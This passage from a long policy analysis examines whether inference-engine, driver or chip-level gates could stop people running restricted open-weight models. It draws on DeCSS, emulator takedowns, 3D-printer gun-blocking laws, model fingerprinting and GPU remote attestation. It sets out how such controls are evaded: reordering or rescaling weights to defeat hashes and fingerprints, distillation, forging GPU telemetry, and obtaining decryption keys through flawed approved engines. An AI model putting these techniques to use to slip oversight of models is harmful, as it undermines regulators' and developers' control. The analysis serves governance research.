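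The studios won in court, but DeCSS remained easy to find. Opponents printed the code on T-shirts and rewrote it as a poem. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen in January 2003, and an appeals court acquitted him again that December. In February 2004 a California appeals court threw out an injunction in a separate trade-secret case, because by then so many people had copies that CSS was probably no longer secret. VideoLAN, a group based in France, still publishes a free library that decrypts DVDs.

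The law had much more effect on companies. 321 Studios sold DVD-copying programs in American shops until a federal court ruled against it in February 2004, and the company closed that August.

Like an inference engine for released weights, DeCSS never needed to change much. The studios couldn't replace CSS, the DVD encryption it broke, without making millions of players and discs useless, just as a developer can't change a model that people have already downloaded. The DMCA bans tools for breaking such locks, but that gives nobody grounds to remove llama.cpp, because a released GGUF file has no lock and llama.cpp reads it as a word processor reads a document. Congress would have to pass a new law to create those grounds.

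That law might survive a free-speech challenge, given the reasoning in the DeCSS appeal. But that case concerned a program whose main function was to unlock DVDs, while an inference engine has a great many lawful uses. A judge might well find that a ban on every unrestricted version went much further than necessary.

### The Yuzu emulator and its successors

Yuzu was an open-source emulator that let computers run games made for Nintendo's Switch console. Nintendo sued its developer, Tropic Haze, in February 2024. According to the law firm WSGR, Nintendo alleged that one game was playable on Yuzu a week and a half before its official release, and that people illegally downloaded it more than a million times in that period. Tropic Haze settled within about a week. It paid $2.4 million, stopped supporting Yuzu and surrendered its website. Engadget's *Makers of Switch emulator Yuzu quickly settle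 with Nintendo for $2.4 million* adds that the company had to give up any similar software that gets around Nintendo's protection measures.

Two successors, Nuzu and Suyu, were already online when TechPowerUp reported the settlement. The developer of Ryujinx, the other leading Switch emulator, closed his project that autumn under pressure from Nintendo. Cpt.Jank reported in *Ryujinx Switch Emulator May Live On in Posthumous Project Fork* that a fork appeared within weeks.

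Nintendo then pursued the copies on GitHub. When GitHub accepts a DMCA complaint, it can disable a project and all of its forks on the site at once. In 2024, it removed 8,535 copies of Yuzu after one notice (TorrentFreak, *Nintendo DMCA Notice Wipes Out 8,535 Yuzu Repos, Mig Switch Also Targeted*). A year after the lawsuit, it removed 4,238 repositories after a notice that named nine Ryujinx projects (TorrentFreak, *Nintendo Easily Kills 4,238 Switch Emu Repos on Yuzu Lawsuit Anniversary*).

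Other successors kept appearing. In February 2026 Nintendo targeted 13 emulators. *Nintendo just went nuclear on Switch emulators (again)* (Gangwar, 2026) counted more than 400 removals in August, including 311 of Suyu and its forks. *Nintendo’s Latest Volley Of DMCA Takedowns Wipes Over 200 Nintendo Switch Projects* (Parker, 2026) reported that Nintendo's notices removed about 217 more projects in November. Of these, 71 belonged to Citron Neo, another fork of Yuzu, and most of the rest held firmware for chips that bypass the console's security.

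Nintendo has spent more than two and a half years removing forks of a program whose developers gave up in a week. Removing them from GitHub still makes the emulators harder to find and forces their volunteers to arrange their own hosting. A developer of Eden, one of the 13, told users they might have to download future versions from somewhere other than GitHub, according to MMOHuts' *Nintendo hits more Switch emulators on GitHub with DMCA takedown notices*. Other volunteers may have decided the work wasn't worth the legal risk.

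People who only want to play existing games have lost much less. Any game that worked on Yuzu's last version will still work on a saved copy of that version, just as Llama 3.1 would still run on an old copy of llama.cpp.

Nintendo had two advantages that an opponent of unrestricted engines would lack. It encrypts its games, so it could use the DMCA against a program that decrypted them. It also loses money when people play pirated copies, and has lawyers who keep looking for emulators. Meta and Alibaba released their weights for people to run, so they have no reason to sue the makers of engines. A new law would need a public agency to find unrestricted engines and take legal action against them, even though large companies use this kind of software every day.

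### Laws that require 3D printers to block guns

Two American states have recently tried to put a check inside 3D printers that blocks files describing guns. A 3D printer builds an object from a digital file, and many hobbyists run theirs on open-source firmware, such as Marlin or Klipper, which they can edit and reinstall. If a manufacturer added a check to this firmware, the printer's owner could remove it in the same way as a check in llama.cpp.

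New York acted first, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed its law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget. The law forbids selling or delivering a 3D printer unless it checks each file and refuses those that would produce a firearm or illegal parts. Consumer Rights Wiki's *New York 3D printer blocking technology mandate* gives the penalty as $5,000 for each unlawful sale. The requirement isn't in force yet and will take effect one year after a state agency publishes performance standards. Before publishing them, the agency has to wait for a panel of experts, who can postpone the requirement if they find that the technology isn't feasible.

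California's bill, AB 2047, was originally stronger. The digital-rights group EFF complained that the original draft required manufacturers to prevent their printers from working with third-party software. A later draft made it a crime to disable the blocking system, and EFF argued that this would effectively criminalise third-party open-source firmware, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*.

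California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes an option in the June version for designs compatible with open-source architecture, provided that they were as hard to defeat as closed ones. It is hard to see how a manufacturer could have met that condition with firmware that the owner is free to rewrite. The June version also limited the crime to people who intended to make firearms, or who distributed modified printers to help others make them illegally, so an ordinary hobbyist could have replaced the firmware without breaking that rule.

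By the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 26 September 2026, legislators had dropped both the crime and the option for open source. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), bans the sale of printers without blocking technology only if ASTM International, a private standards body, publishes a standard showing that the technology is feasible. From July 2027, California's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has done so. If it has, the department has 24 months to issue its own rules, and the ban begins a year later. If ASTM published just before the deadline of 1 July 2029, the ban might not begin until the middle of 2032. If it publishes nothing by then, the department can stop checking and the ban may never begin.

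Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, argued for it by citing a report from Everytown, the gun-safety group that sponsored the bill. According to the report, recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. Farrar explains in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that supporters are betting the technology will be inconvenient enough to discourage most people who would otherwise print a gun. Gun-rights groups reply that anyone determined to make a gun will find a way around the software.

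A similar law for inference engines would be harder to enforce. Printers are physical products, and a state can fine the shop that sells them. California's ban covers only sales and paid transfers, so the same wording wouldn't cover llama.cpp, which is free. The ban also doesn't prohibit owners from changing the firmware afterwards. A state could instead require firms that sell computers with an engine installed, or that charge for access to one, to use an approved version. Those firms would probably comply, and their customers would get the gate by default, but anyone could still install another engine.

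Neither state has shown that the check can work. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) argues that it can't, because software that checks only a shape can't tell a gun barrel from an ordinary tube. Both legislatures had enough doubt to make their sales bans wait until experts find the technology feasible. A law that required engines to refuse certain models would depend on a similar finding about weight files.

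## Whether a gate can recognise a model

A gate that refuses particular models has to tell them apart from everything else that runs on the same machine, and has to recognise copies that people have converted, compressed or retrained. How much information it has depends on where it is placed.

### What each layer receives

GGUF and Safetensors files label every tensor, so a check in the inference engine can find and read the weights in any part of any layer before the model runs.

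The driver handles memory blocks that contain the weights without their labels, and the engine may have rearranged the weights to suit the GPU. The driver can easily observe the size of each multiplication, which helps narrow down the model's architecture. *InferNet* (2023) describes an attack that works out a network's architecture from its kernel calls, memory use and clock speed. But many models share an architecture. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, a French company's model, both have 32 layers, and the tensors in each layer have the same shapes in both models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) traces 21 models with the architecture of Meta's original 7B Llama to six base models, each trained separately from scratch.

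*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that matrix multiplications make up more than 90% of the operations the chip performs for a large language model. Plenty of scientific software multiplies matrices too. Firmware could in principle search the GPU's memory for a restricted model, but it would first have to work out where each tensor began, what order the tensors were in and how the engine had encoded the numbers. A user trying to hide the model could change all of these.

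### Why a hash misses altered copies

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, and changing a single bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash. Comparing hashes can therefore show whether two files are identical, but not whether they are similar.

People often alter model files for ordinary reasons. Quantisation and fine-tuning (further training) change the weights and therefore the hash. Converting a model from Safetensors to GGUF changes the file's layout, and for Llama-type models the usual converter also reorders the rows of some tensors (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). Even correcting a spelling mistake in a GGUF file's description changes the file's hash.

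A blocklist could hash each tensor separately, ignoring the description, and include the best-known quantised versions. That would probably catch most casual users, who download a popular file and run it unchanged. But anyone can use llama.cpp's quantisation tool to make a new version in minutes, and its hash won't be on the list.

### Different weights, same output

Quantisation and fine-tuning change what a model computes, if only slightly. Someone can also change the weights without changing the output.

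Suppose a small network computes *y* = *W*<sub>2</sub>σ(*W*<sub>1</sub>*x*), where *x* is the input, *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> are tables of weights, and σ is a function that acts on each number separately. Each row of *W*<sub>1</sub> produces one intermediate number, and the matching column of *W*<sub>2</sub> determines how that number affects the output. If someone reorders the rows of *W*<sub>1</sub> and the columns of *W*<sub>2</sub> in the same way, each intermediate number is still multiplied by the same weights, so the output doesn't change.

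In symbols, reordering means multiplying by a permutation matrix *P*, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Since σ applies the same operation to each number, σ(*PW*<sub>1</sub>*x*) = *P*σ(*W*<sub>1</sub>*x*). The transpose *P*<sup>T</sup> undoes the reordering, so *W*<sub>2</sub>*P*<sup>T</sup>σ(*PW*<sub>1</sub>*x*) = *W*<sub>2</sub>*P*<sup>T</sup>*P*σ(*W*<sub>1</sub>*x*) = *y*.

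Suppose *W*<sub>1</sub> = [[1, 2], [3, −1]], *W*<sub>2</sub> = [2, 5] and *x* = (1, 1), and let σ be ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The intermediate numbers are 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 − 1 = 2, and the output is 2×3 + 5×2 = 16. Swapping the rows of *W*<sub>1</sub> and the entries of *W*<sub>2</sub> gives *W*<sub>1</sub> = [[3, −1], [1, 2]] and *W*<sub>2</sub> = [5, 2]. The intermediate numbers are then 2 and 3, and the output is still 5×2 + 2×3 = 16. But the file that held 1, 2, 3, −1, 2, 5 now holds 3, −1, 1, 2, 5, 2, so its hash is different.

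A layer with *m* intermediate numbers has up to *m*! equivalent orderings. Zhu and colleagues show that the slightly more complicated layers of real language models can be reordered in the same way. In Llama 3.1 8B, *m* is 14,336, so the number of orderings for one layer has more than 53,000 digits, and a user can reorder each of the 32 layers separately. Reordering requires no training and very little computing.

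A check could undo the reordering by sorting the rows before hashing them, but it would miss other changes. In the example, doubling the first row of *W*<sub>1</sub> to (2, 4) and halving its weight in *W*<sub>2</sub> to 1 still gives 1×6 + 5×2 = 16. *FNF* (2026) notes that reordering and rescaling together can hide a model from simple methods that compare weights directly. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) also describes rotations of the vectors that pass between layers. Rotations can be arbitrarily small, so a model has infinitely many equivalent versions, at least before the computer rounds the numbers.

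### Fingerprints that survive alteration

A model fingerprint is a looser test that checks whether one set of weights descends from another. Researchers have developed fingerprints mainly to expose plagiarism. Fingerprints work because training starts from random numbers, so two developers who separately train models of the same design end up with unrelated weights. Fine-tuning, however, usually changes a model's weights only a little.

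Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares two models by sampling the same positions in their tensors and calculating the cosine similarity of the samples, along with three other measures. It first expands quantised weights and reverses the converter's reordering. A 4-bit GGUF copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in a test. It also made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models, though with a sample that small the true false-match rate could still be nearly 3%.

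This would be practical inside an inference engine. For a model with seven billion weights, modelDNA reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte download and takes about two minutes without a GPU. Each fingerprint is about 1.5 megabytes, so an engine could store a hundred of them in 150 megabytes without containing any of the blocked models.

Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, calculates how likely a match is to be a coincidence. It first finds the rotation that best lines up one model's embeddings, which hold one vector for each token, with the other's. It then finds the reordering of the vectors' coordinates that is closest to that rotation, and calculates a score *c* for how well the rotation and reordering agree. If the models were unrelated, the probability of a score that high would be at most about *n*!·*e*<sup>−*c*²/2</sup>, where *n* is the length of the vectors. The factor *n*!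 accounts for choosing the best of *n*! reorderings.

To test this, they discarded the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model with *n* = 896, and trained new ones with a different vocabulary. After 1.6 billion tokens, *c* was 94.5, too low to count as evidence. After 12 billion, it was 325.9, and the probability of a coincidence was below 1 in 10<sup>20,000</sup>. They also tried to hide models by adding random noise to their embeddings. With noise as large as a typical weight, the score stayed above 99% of its maximum, but the models' accuracy on a multiple-choice exam fell from 50% or more to about 27%, close to guessing.

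MDIR was compared with four earlier methods on a benchmark called LeaFBench. Like MDIR, HuRef and PDF use only the weights, while REEF and a gradient-based method have to run the models. The table shows the percentage of related models that each method detected when set to allow 1% false matches.

| Method | Access | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| modelDNA | Samples of the suspect's weights; stored fingerprints of possible parents | About two minutes, no GPU | 13 of 13 parents found, no false matches in 107 comparisons |
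| MDIR | Both models' weights | One pair of tensors at a time, without running either model | 100% |
| PDF | Both models' weights | Statistics for each layer, without running either model | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Both models' weights | Products of certain tensors, without running either model | 94.3% |
| REEF | Both models' weights | Runs both models on the same inputs | 63.4% |
| Gradient method | Both models' weights | Runs both models and computes gradients | 37.4% |

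Zhu and colleagues offer two tests. The one that needs less compute compares weights, and it found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models. It recognised a descendant of Llama 2 even after another 750 billion tokens of training, but it fails if someone reorders the rows of the weight matrices. The other test runs both models on the same text and matches up their intermediate values by how those values respond to the text, so reordering makes no difference. This test also separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones, and it still worked after the researchers retrained one of a model's layers from scratch.

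Another approach is to compare singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Rotating or reordering a matrix doesn't change them. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.987 for this approach, where 1 would mean no missed or false matches. The method still found the source of models that had lost up to 70% of their weights.

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains that tests using only a model's answers are less reliable than tests that examine its weights, because outputs vary more than weights do. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, sends a suspect model a set of prompts and measures whether its answers match a possible parent's more often than they match those of unrelated models. An inference engine has the weights, so it can use the more reliable methods, but these may not work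 on every kind of model. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that weight-based fingerprints designed for text models were much worse at identifying models that also handle other kinds of input, such as images.

### What a fingerprint leaves open

Given these results, a fingerprint blocklist could plausibly work when users aren't trying to evade it. It would detect quantised copies and ordinary fine-tunes, which a list of hashes would miss.

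A fingerprint identifies a model's ancestry, not its behaviour. One fine-tune of Llama 2 had changed so little that modelDNA labelled it a quantised copy, with a similarity of 0.9998. A fine-tune that removes a model's safeguards could be just as close to the original, so a regulator who wanted to allow ordinary Llama but refuse the "uncensored" versions would need a much finer test. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) makes some progress towards one by measuring the directions in which the weights stretch vectors. This method can detect differences that come from the amount of data and the technique used in later training, but those differences don't show whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

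Someone also has to decide how closely a model must be related to a restricted one for the gate to block it. Chen and colleagues tested more than 110 pairs of models. Earlier fingerprints recognised models that shared a base, but often could not distinguish pairs of different sizes from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, from pairs by unrelated developers. Chen and colleagues' own measure separated the groups better. A gate would need a test like this to block the whole Qwen2.5 series, but not to block one particular model.

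Distillation avoids weight fingerprints. A user can train a new model on a restricted model's answers, and the new model gains some of the original's abilities without copying any of its weights. This takes far more computation than reordering rows of weights, and the copy may be worse.

Deliberately disguising a model takes less effort. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that reordering or rotating the weights defeats three of modelDNA's four measures, and that other researchers have published attacks on fingerprints that had seemed robust. modelDNA also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, a 48-layer model whose developers built it by stacking layers copied from the 32-layer Mistral 7B. MDIR recognised SOLAR and identified where each layer came from, but Zhang and Goldstein concede that some combinations of changes might escape it.

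A gate on the user's own machine is even easier to evade, because the user has a copy of the check. A determined user can alter the model and rerun the check until the model passes.

### Detecting AI work

A gate in the driver or the chip might be designed to recognise a model from how the hardware behaves, without examining the weights. Most research on such signals is about detecting whether a GPU is training a model, rather than identifying the model. That matters to governments because some proposed rules would apply only to large training runs.

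In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) cited 95% accuracy for identifying AI training in clouds whose customers cooperate, and warned in April that nobody had systematically tested this against evasion. The figure comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which describes the task slightly differently, as telling AI workloads apart across ten model architectures. Under both descriptions, the classifiers sorted jobs into broad types.

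*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether a classifier could detect training that someone was trying to hide. The classifier used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. It told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Training is hard to hide because it takes about three times as much computation as inference (running a model) for the same number of tokens. When attackers who had studied an earlier version of the classifier disguised their training in ways the newer one had no examples of, it caught 43% to 87% of cases. These results also assume that the readings are genuine, but an owner who controls the machine's software could forge them.

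Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the forgery problem by clamping a current probe to the power supply cables of an NVIDIA H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had no recordings of. This helps someone looking for secret training runs, but it means the classifier relies on what models have in common, whereas a gate for released weights must distinguish one model from another. Running a restricted model at home is inference, just like running a permitted one. Rahman and Tajdari put Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek models in the same category.

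Monfared and colleagues assume that neither the computer nor its GPU is trustworthy. They have a remote party send the GPU puzzles, such as multiplying two large matrices, and time the replies. A GPU that is busy with other work replies more slowly. The delay gives an estimate of how busy the GPU is, but it doesn't show whether the other work is a language model or something else, such as a weather forecast.

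Hardware signals can sometimes reveal more than this. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the architectures and weights of neural networks from physical signals. Rahman and Tajdari mention WAVE, which uses detailed GPU counters to distinguish families of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy. WAVE adds at least 1,200% to the running time, which few people would accept on their own graphics card, and recognising a family of models does not identify the particular model.

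### Blocklist or allowlist

An allowlist avoids most of the recognition problem because the gate only has to check whether a file has a valid signature, not work out what the file is. An altered copy of a restricted model lacks a valid signature, however well disguised it is, and so does any other model that nobody has submitted for approval.

Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. Suppose, for illustration, that each holds one model. Suppose also that one of these models is restricted and has 1,000 altered copies, that 10,000 others have approved signatures, and that a fingerprint test catches 95% of the altered copies and wrongly matches 1% of unrelated models.

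| Policy | Restricted versions refused, out of 1,001 | Other models refused |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of hashes | 1 | 0 |
| Blocklist of fingerprints | About 951 | About 29,000 |
| Allowlist of signatures | 1,001 | About 2,889,000 |

The allowlist blocks every version of the restricted model and more than 99% of other models. Approving the rest would require 2.9 million reviews, which at an hour each would take about 1,600 years of full-time work, and people upload new models every day.

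A regulator could save time by extending a model's approval to its descendants. More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face don't state a parent, but fingerprints could identify many of the missing parents. At two minutes per model, 1,000 computers could check every model on the site in about four days. But approving every descendant of Llama would also approve the ones without safeguards. The regulator could instead approve only descendants made by certain operations, such as quantisation. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, have built a system that records such operations in signed reports, but it needs special data-centre hardware that a hobbyist won't have.

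The count also leaves out models that never reach Hugging Face. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records may not want to show it to an outside reviewer. A researcher may save a new version of a model every hour and want to test each one straight away. A regulator could let both sign their own models, but if that permission is easy to get, a determined weight holder can get it too.

An allowlist in an inference engine would affect only AI models. A driver or chip can't reliably distinguish weights from other data, so an allowlist there might also have to cover games, video editors and the programs that students write for their coursework. An allowlist would suit a machine with a narrow job much better. A bank that runs three models on its own servers, for example, could sign those three and block everything else.

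## What hardware attestation proves, and to whom

A bank that sets up its servers to allow only three signed models knows the restriction is in place, but an outside regulator has to take the bank's word for it. Remote attestation gives outsiders some evidence through a chip's signed report on the hardware and software in use. It is easy to confuse with three other security features, and whether it can restrict released weights depends on how it differs from them.

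### Four features that sound alike

In secure boot, a machine checks the signatures on its start-up code. This keeps out tampered firmware, but nobody outside the machine learns the result.

With remote attestation, a machine hashes the software it loads and signs a list of the hashes for someone else to check. This doesn't stop the owner from loading and running unexpected software, but the list will then contain an unexpected hash.

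Confidential computing protects data during processing by running the computation in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated region whose memory the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. The industry's standard definition, quoted in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), also requires the environment to support attestation, so TEEs usually include it.

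Local enforcement means that the chip itself blocks code or data that lacks an accepted signature or licence. For example, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposes chips that would run computations of a certain size only with an unexpired licence.

A chip can have one of these features without the others. NVIDIA says its GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the V100 in 2017 but gained measured boot, which attestation depends on, only with the Hopper generation in 2022.

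Suppose an engineer deletes a safety filter from vLLM and starts the altered engine on a server. Secure boot doesn't stop it, because the firmware and operating system haven't changed. Confidential computing would hide the altered engine's data from whoever operates the server. With attestation, anyone who receives the attestation report could see that the engine isn't the official one. Only local enforcement could block the engine without relying on an outside party.

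### How a chip attests

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how attestation operates on NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper GPU. NVIDIA has published few details, so they combined its patents and public statements with messages they intercepted between the driver and the chip. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. Every chip has a different key, and only a small security processor on the GPU can read it. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key.
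2. When the GPU starts, it checks the signatures on its firmware (this part is secure boot) and records hashes of the firmware and its settings. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The GPU mixes its fused secret with some of the measurements to derive an attestation key. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
4. A verifier requests a report. The GPU returns 64 measurement records and the versions of its driver and firmware, signed with the attestation key.
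5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplies the others.
6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed list of correct measurements for that driver and firmware, and compares it with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU isn't in the expected state.

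The request should also include a fresh random number for the chip to sign, as Gloria Z points out. Otherwise the operator could save a good report and send it again after changing the software.

Many machines combine the measurements of successive boot stages into one value. If *m* is the current value and *s* is the next stage's code, the new value is *H*(*m* ‖ *H*(*s*)), where *H* is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. A change to the bootloader therefore changes the value at that stage and at every later one. Code that loads later cannot restore the expected value unless someone breaks the hash function.

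If every check succeeds, the verifier knows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running known firmware in a known configuration. The verifier then decides what to do. In NVIDIA's own system, the user chooses whether to mark the GPU as ready for work.

The GPU's report doesn't identify the inference engine or the model. The engine runs mainly on the CPU, so its hash has to come from the CPU's report. Neither report covers the weights unless a measured program hashes them. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed that incomplete measurement is a source of vulnerabilities. If the measurement leaves out a setting that switches off a filter, the operator can change that setting without changing the hash.

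### Joining a protected virtual machine to a GPU

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that can share one physical machine with others. The program that manages it, the hypervisor, can normally read its memory. Intel and AMD make processors that support confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never has. NVIDIA's confidential computing works only with a confidential virtual machine.

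When the GPU starts in this mode, NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. They use it to derive separate keys for each channel and direction of traffic, 44 in all on an H100. Whoever controls the host computer can access the link between the CPU and the GPU, so the virtual machine encrypts the weights and prompts before they leave its memory and places the ciphertext in a shared buffer. The GPU reads the ciphertext and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

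A firewall stops the host from reading that region and hides most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million register addresses from the host, 8% returned a non-zero value in ordinary mode and 0.02% did in confidential mode.

The weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the model runs, because the GPU has to read them to multiply by them. The memory chips are in the same package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the package from their analysis because these would probably destroy the silicon. They found smaller leaks. For example, the buffer exposed some information about the driver's commands, and a transfer's duration could reveal its size. They couldn't fully assess the path that an inference engine's own kernels take, because the software is closed.

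NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. One Rubin system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack.

### What the protection costs on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with and without confidential computing on a single machine with eight B200s, which are Blackwell data-centre GPUs.

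| Job | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, patched software | Under 1% |
| Inference with a 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, SGLang engine as shipped | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The large losses come mostly from software that launches many small GPU jobs, called kernels. In confidential mode, each launch takes about 12 microseconds longer because the command travels through an encrypted channel. In one test, vLLM made about 185 launches per round of token generation, which adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time per round rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, and output fell by a third. Bundling the launches removes most of this delay. SGLang had a different problem, because it normally copies each token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on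 the next one, and confidential mode forces the GPU to wait for the copy.

When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the data they send each other reduces performance further. The loss is greatest for long prompts with short answers. The eight-GPU model's performance fell 14% with 256-token answers and about 1% with 2,048-token answers.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting low overheads. But they also published their bad results, and NVIDIA, which has the same interest, reports minimal overheads from its own tests on Blackwell. The benchmark doesn't cover start-up time or attestation, but Chantasantitam and colleagues found that attestation took about a second in most of their tests on an H100. A firm that has this hardware and can configure it properly therefore has little reason to reject the protection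 because of speed.

### The same model published twice

Suppose a developer publishes two copies of a model with eight billion weights. The open folder contains the weights in an ordinary 16-gigabyte Safetensors file, and the sealed folder contains them encrypted with a 256-bit key, *K*. The developer keeps *K* on a key server and approves one engine, a version of vLLM with a built-in safety filter. Dana, who owns a server with an H100, downloads both folders.

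Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic describe a key-release exchange that would work for the sealed folder:

1. Dana's server starts a confidential virtual machine containing the approved engine, and copies the encrypted weights into it.
2. The virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys. The private one never leaves its protected memory.
3. The virtual machine obtains an attestation report that includes its measurements and the temporary public key, and sends the report to the key server.
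4. The key server checks the report. If the measurements match the approved engine, it encrypts *K* with the temporary public key and sends back the result.
5. The virtual machine recovers *K* with its private key, decrypts the weights, and passes them to the GPU through the encrypted channel.

All these messages cross Dana's own network, but she can't read *K* without the virtual machine's private key. She can't substitute her own public key either, because the hardware's signature covers the original one. If she removes the filter from vLLM, the measurement changes, the key server doesn't send *K*, and she can't decrypt the 16 gigabytes of ciphertext.

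*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a commercial system of this kind for large groups of servers. The system releases a key only if the virtual machine is on an allowlist and has recent enough firmware, the application is on a signed list, and the policy for that key permits the combination. In the set-up the paper recommends, the model's owner runs the service that holds the key and can refuse any individual request. An owner who discovers a flaw in an approved engine can therefore stop releasing keys to it. A virtual machine that already has the key could keep running the model until the machine restarts, unless the engine's developers had designed it to request permission again.

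Dana then loads the readable file from the open folder into vLLM without a filter, and it runs. Her H100 could still sign a report with its fused key, but she leaves confidential mode off and never requests one. She loses nothing, because the file already contains every number the calculation needs. Even if she sent the developer a report showing that the filter was gone, the developer could not withhold anything she needs to run the model.

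As long as the open folder exists, or anyone has a copy of it, the sealed folder restricts nobody.

Publishing only the sealed folder would avoid this, but it would take away much of what people value in open models and make the encrypted release closer to a closed model that customers host themselves. The sealed version wouldn't run under llama.cpp on an ordinary laptop, which has no GPU that can attest in this way. Hobbyists couldn't quantise it, and researchers could examine or fine-tune it only through software the developer had approved.

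### What the other party still holds

An attestation report is evidence for someone other than the machine's owner. It affects the owner only if the recipient controls something the owner wants.

| Situation | What the other party holds | Result of a failed check |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted release | The decryption key | The weights stay unreadable |
| Private AI service | The user's prompts | The user's app sends nothing |
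| Company network | Access to the network | The machine can't connect |
| Rented GPU | The machine and the account | The provider can stop the job |
| Hosted chatbot | The customer's business, or a licence | The host may lose it |
| Readable weights on the owner's computer | Nothing the owner needs | None |

Apple, WhatsApp, Google and a smaller company, Tinfoil, have all published designs for AI services that use attestation to show that the operator can't read users' conversations. The app on a user's phone first checks the server's report. It sends the prompt only if the check passes, through an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE.

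Developers of closed models can use the same technology to protect their weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that a developer could install a closed model on a customer's servers without letting the customer see the weights. They also cite a RAND report that strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models so dangerous that states might try to steal them. In both cases the developer has never published the weights in readable form and can still withhold the decryption key.

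A government could require all owners of powerful GPUs to submit regular reports, and fine those who didn't. That might work for large data centres, which are hard to hide. But a missing report from a home computer wouldn't reveal that the computer exists, so the authorities would have to find it some other way before they could fine its owner.

### If the decryption key leaks

If the key *K* leaks, anyone with a copy of the encrypted model can decrypt it. *K* is only 32 bytes long, so anyone who has it could post it in a message. The developer could encrypt the model again with a new key, but the old key would still decrypt every copy already downloaded.

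Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which thieves keep stolen ciphertext until they find a way to decrypt it. A public encrypted release would give everyone the ciphertext from the first day, so the secrecy of the weights would depend on the key alone for as long as the model was worth protecting.

An attacker can get a key without breaking the encryption. A badly written policy might release it to a machine outside a TEE, or someone who takes over an administrator's cloud account could rewrite the policy. An attacker could also run an old version of the engine that has a known flaw. If that version is still on the approved list, it would pass attestation, and the attacker could use the flaw to extract the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a model needs to load, but with thousands of users around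 the world, some model would always be loading.

Encrypting each customer's copy with a different key would help the developer trace a leak but wouldn't limit the damage, because every copy decrypts to the same weights and one decrypted copy is enough to spread them.

Dana also has the server in her own building. Asad and colleagues assume that whoever physically holds the machine won't attack the hardware, and cite recent physical attacks that defeat current TEEs. That assumption is reasonable for a large cloud company with a reputation to protect, but much less reasonable for every member of the public who wants to run the model.

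### Renting a GPU in the cloud

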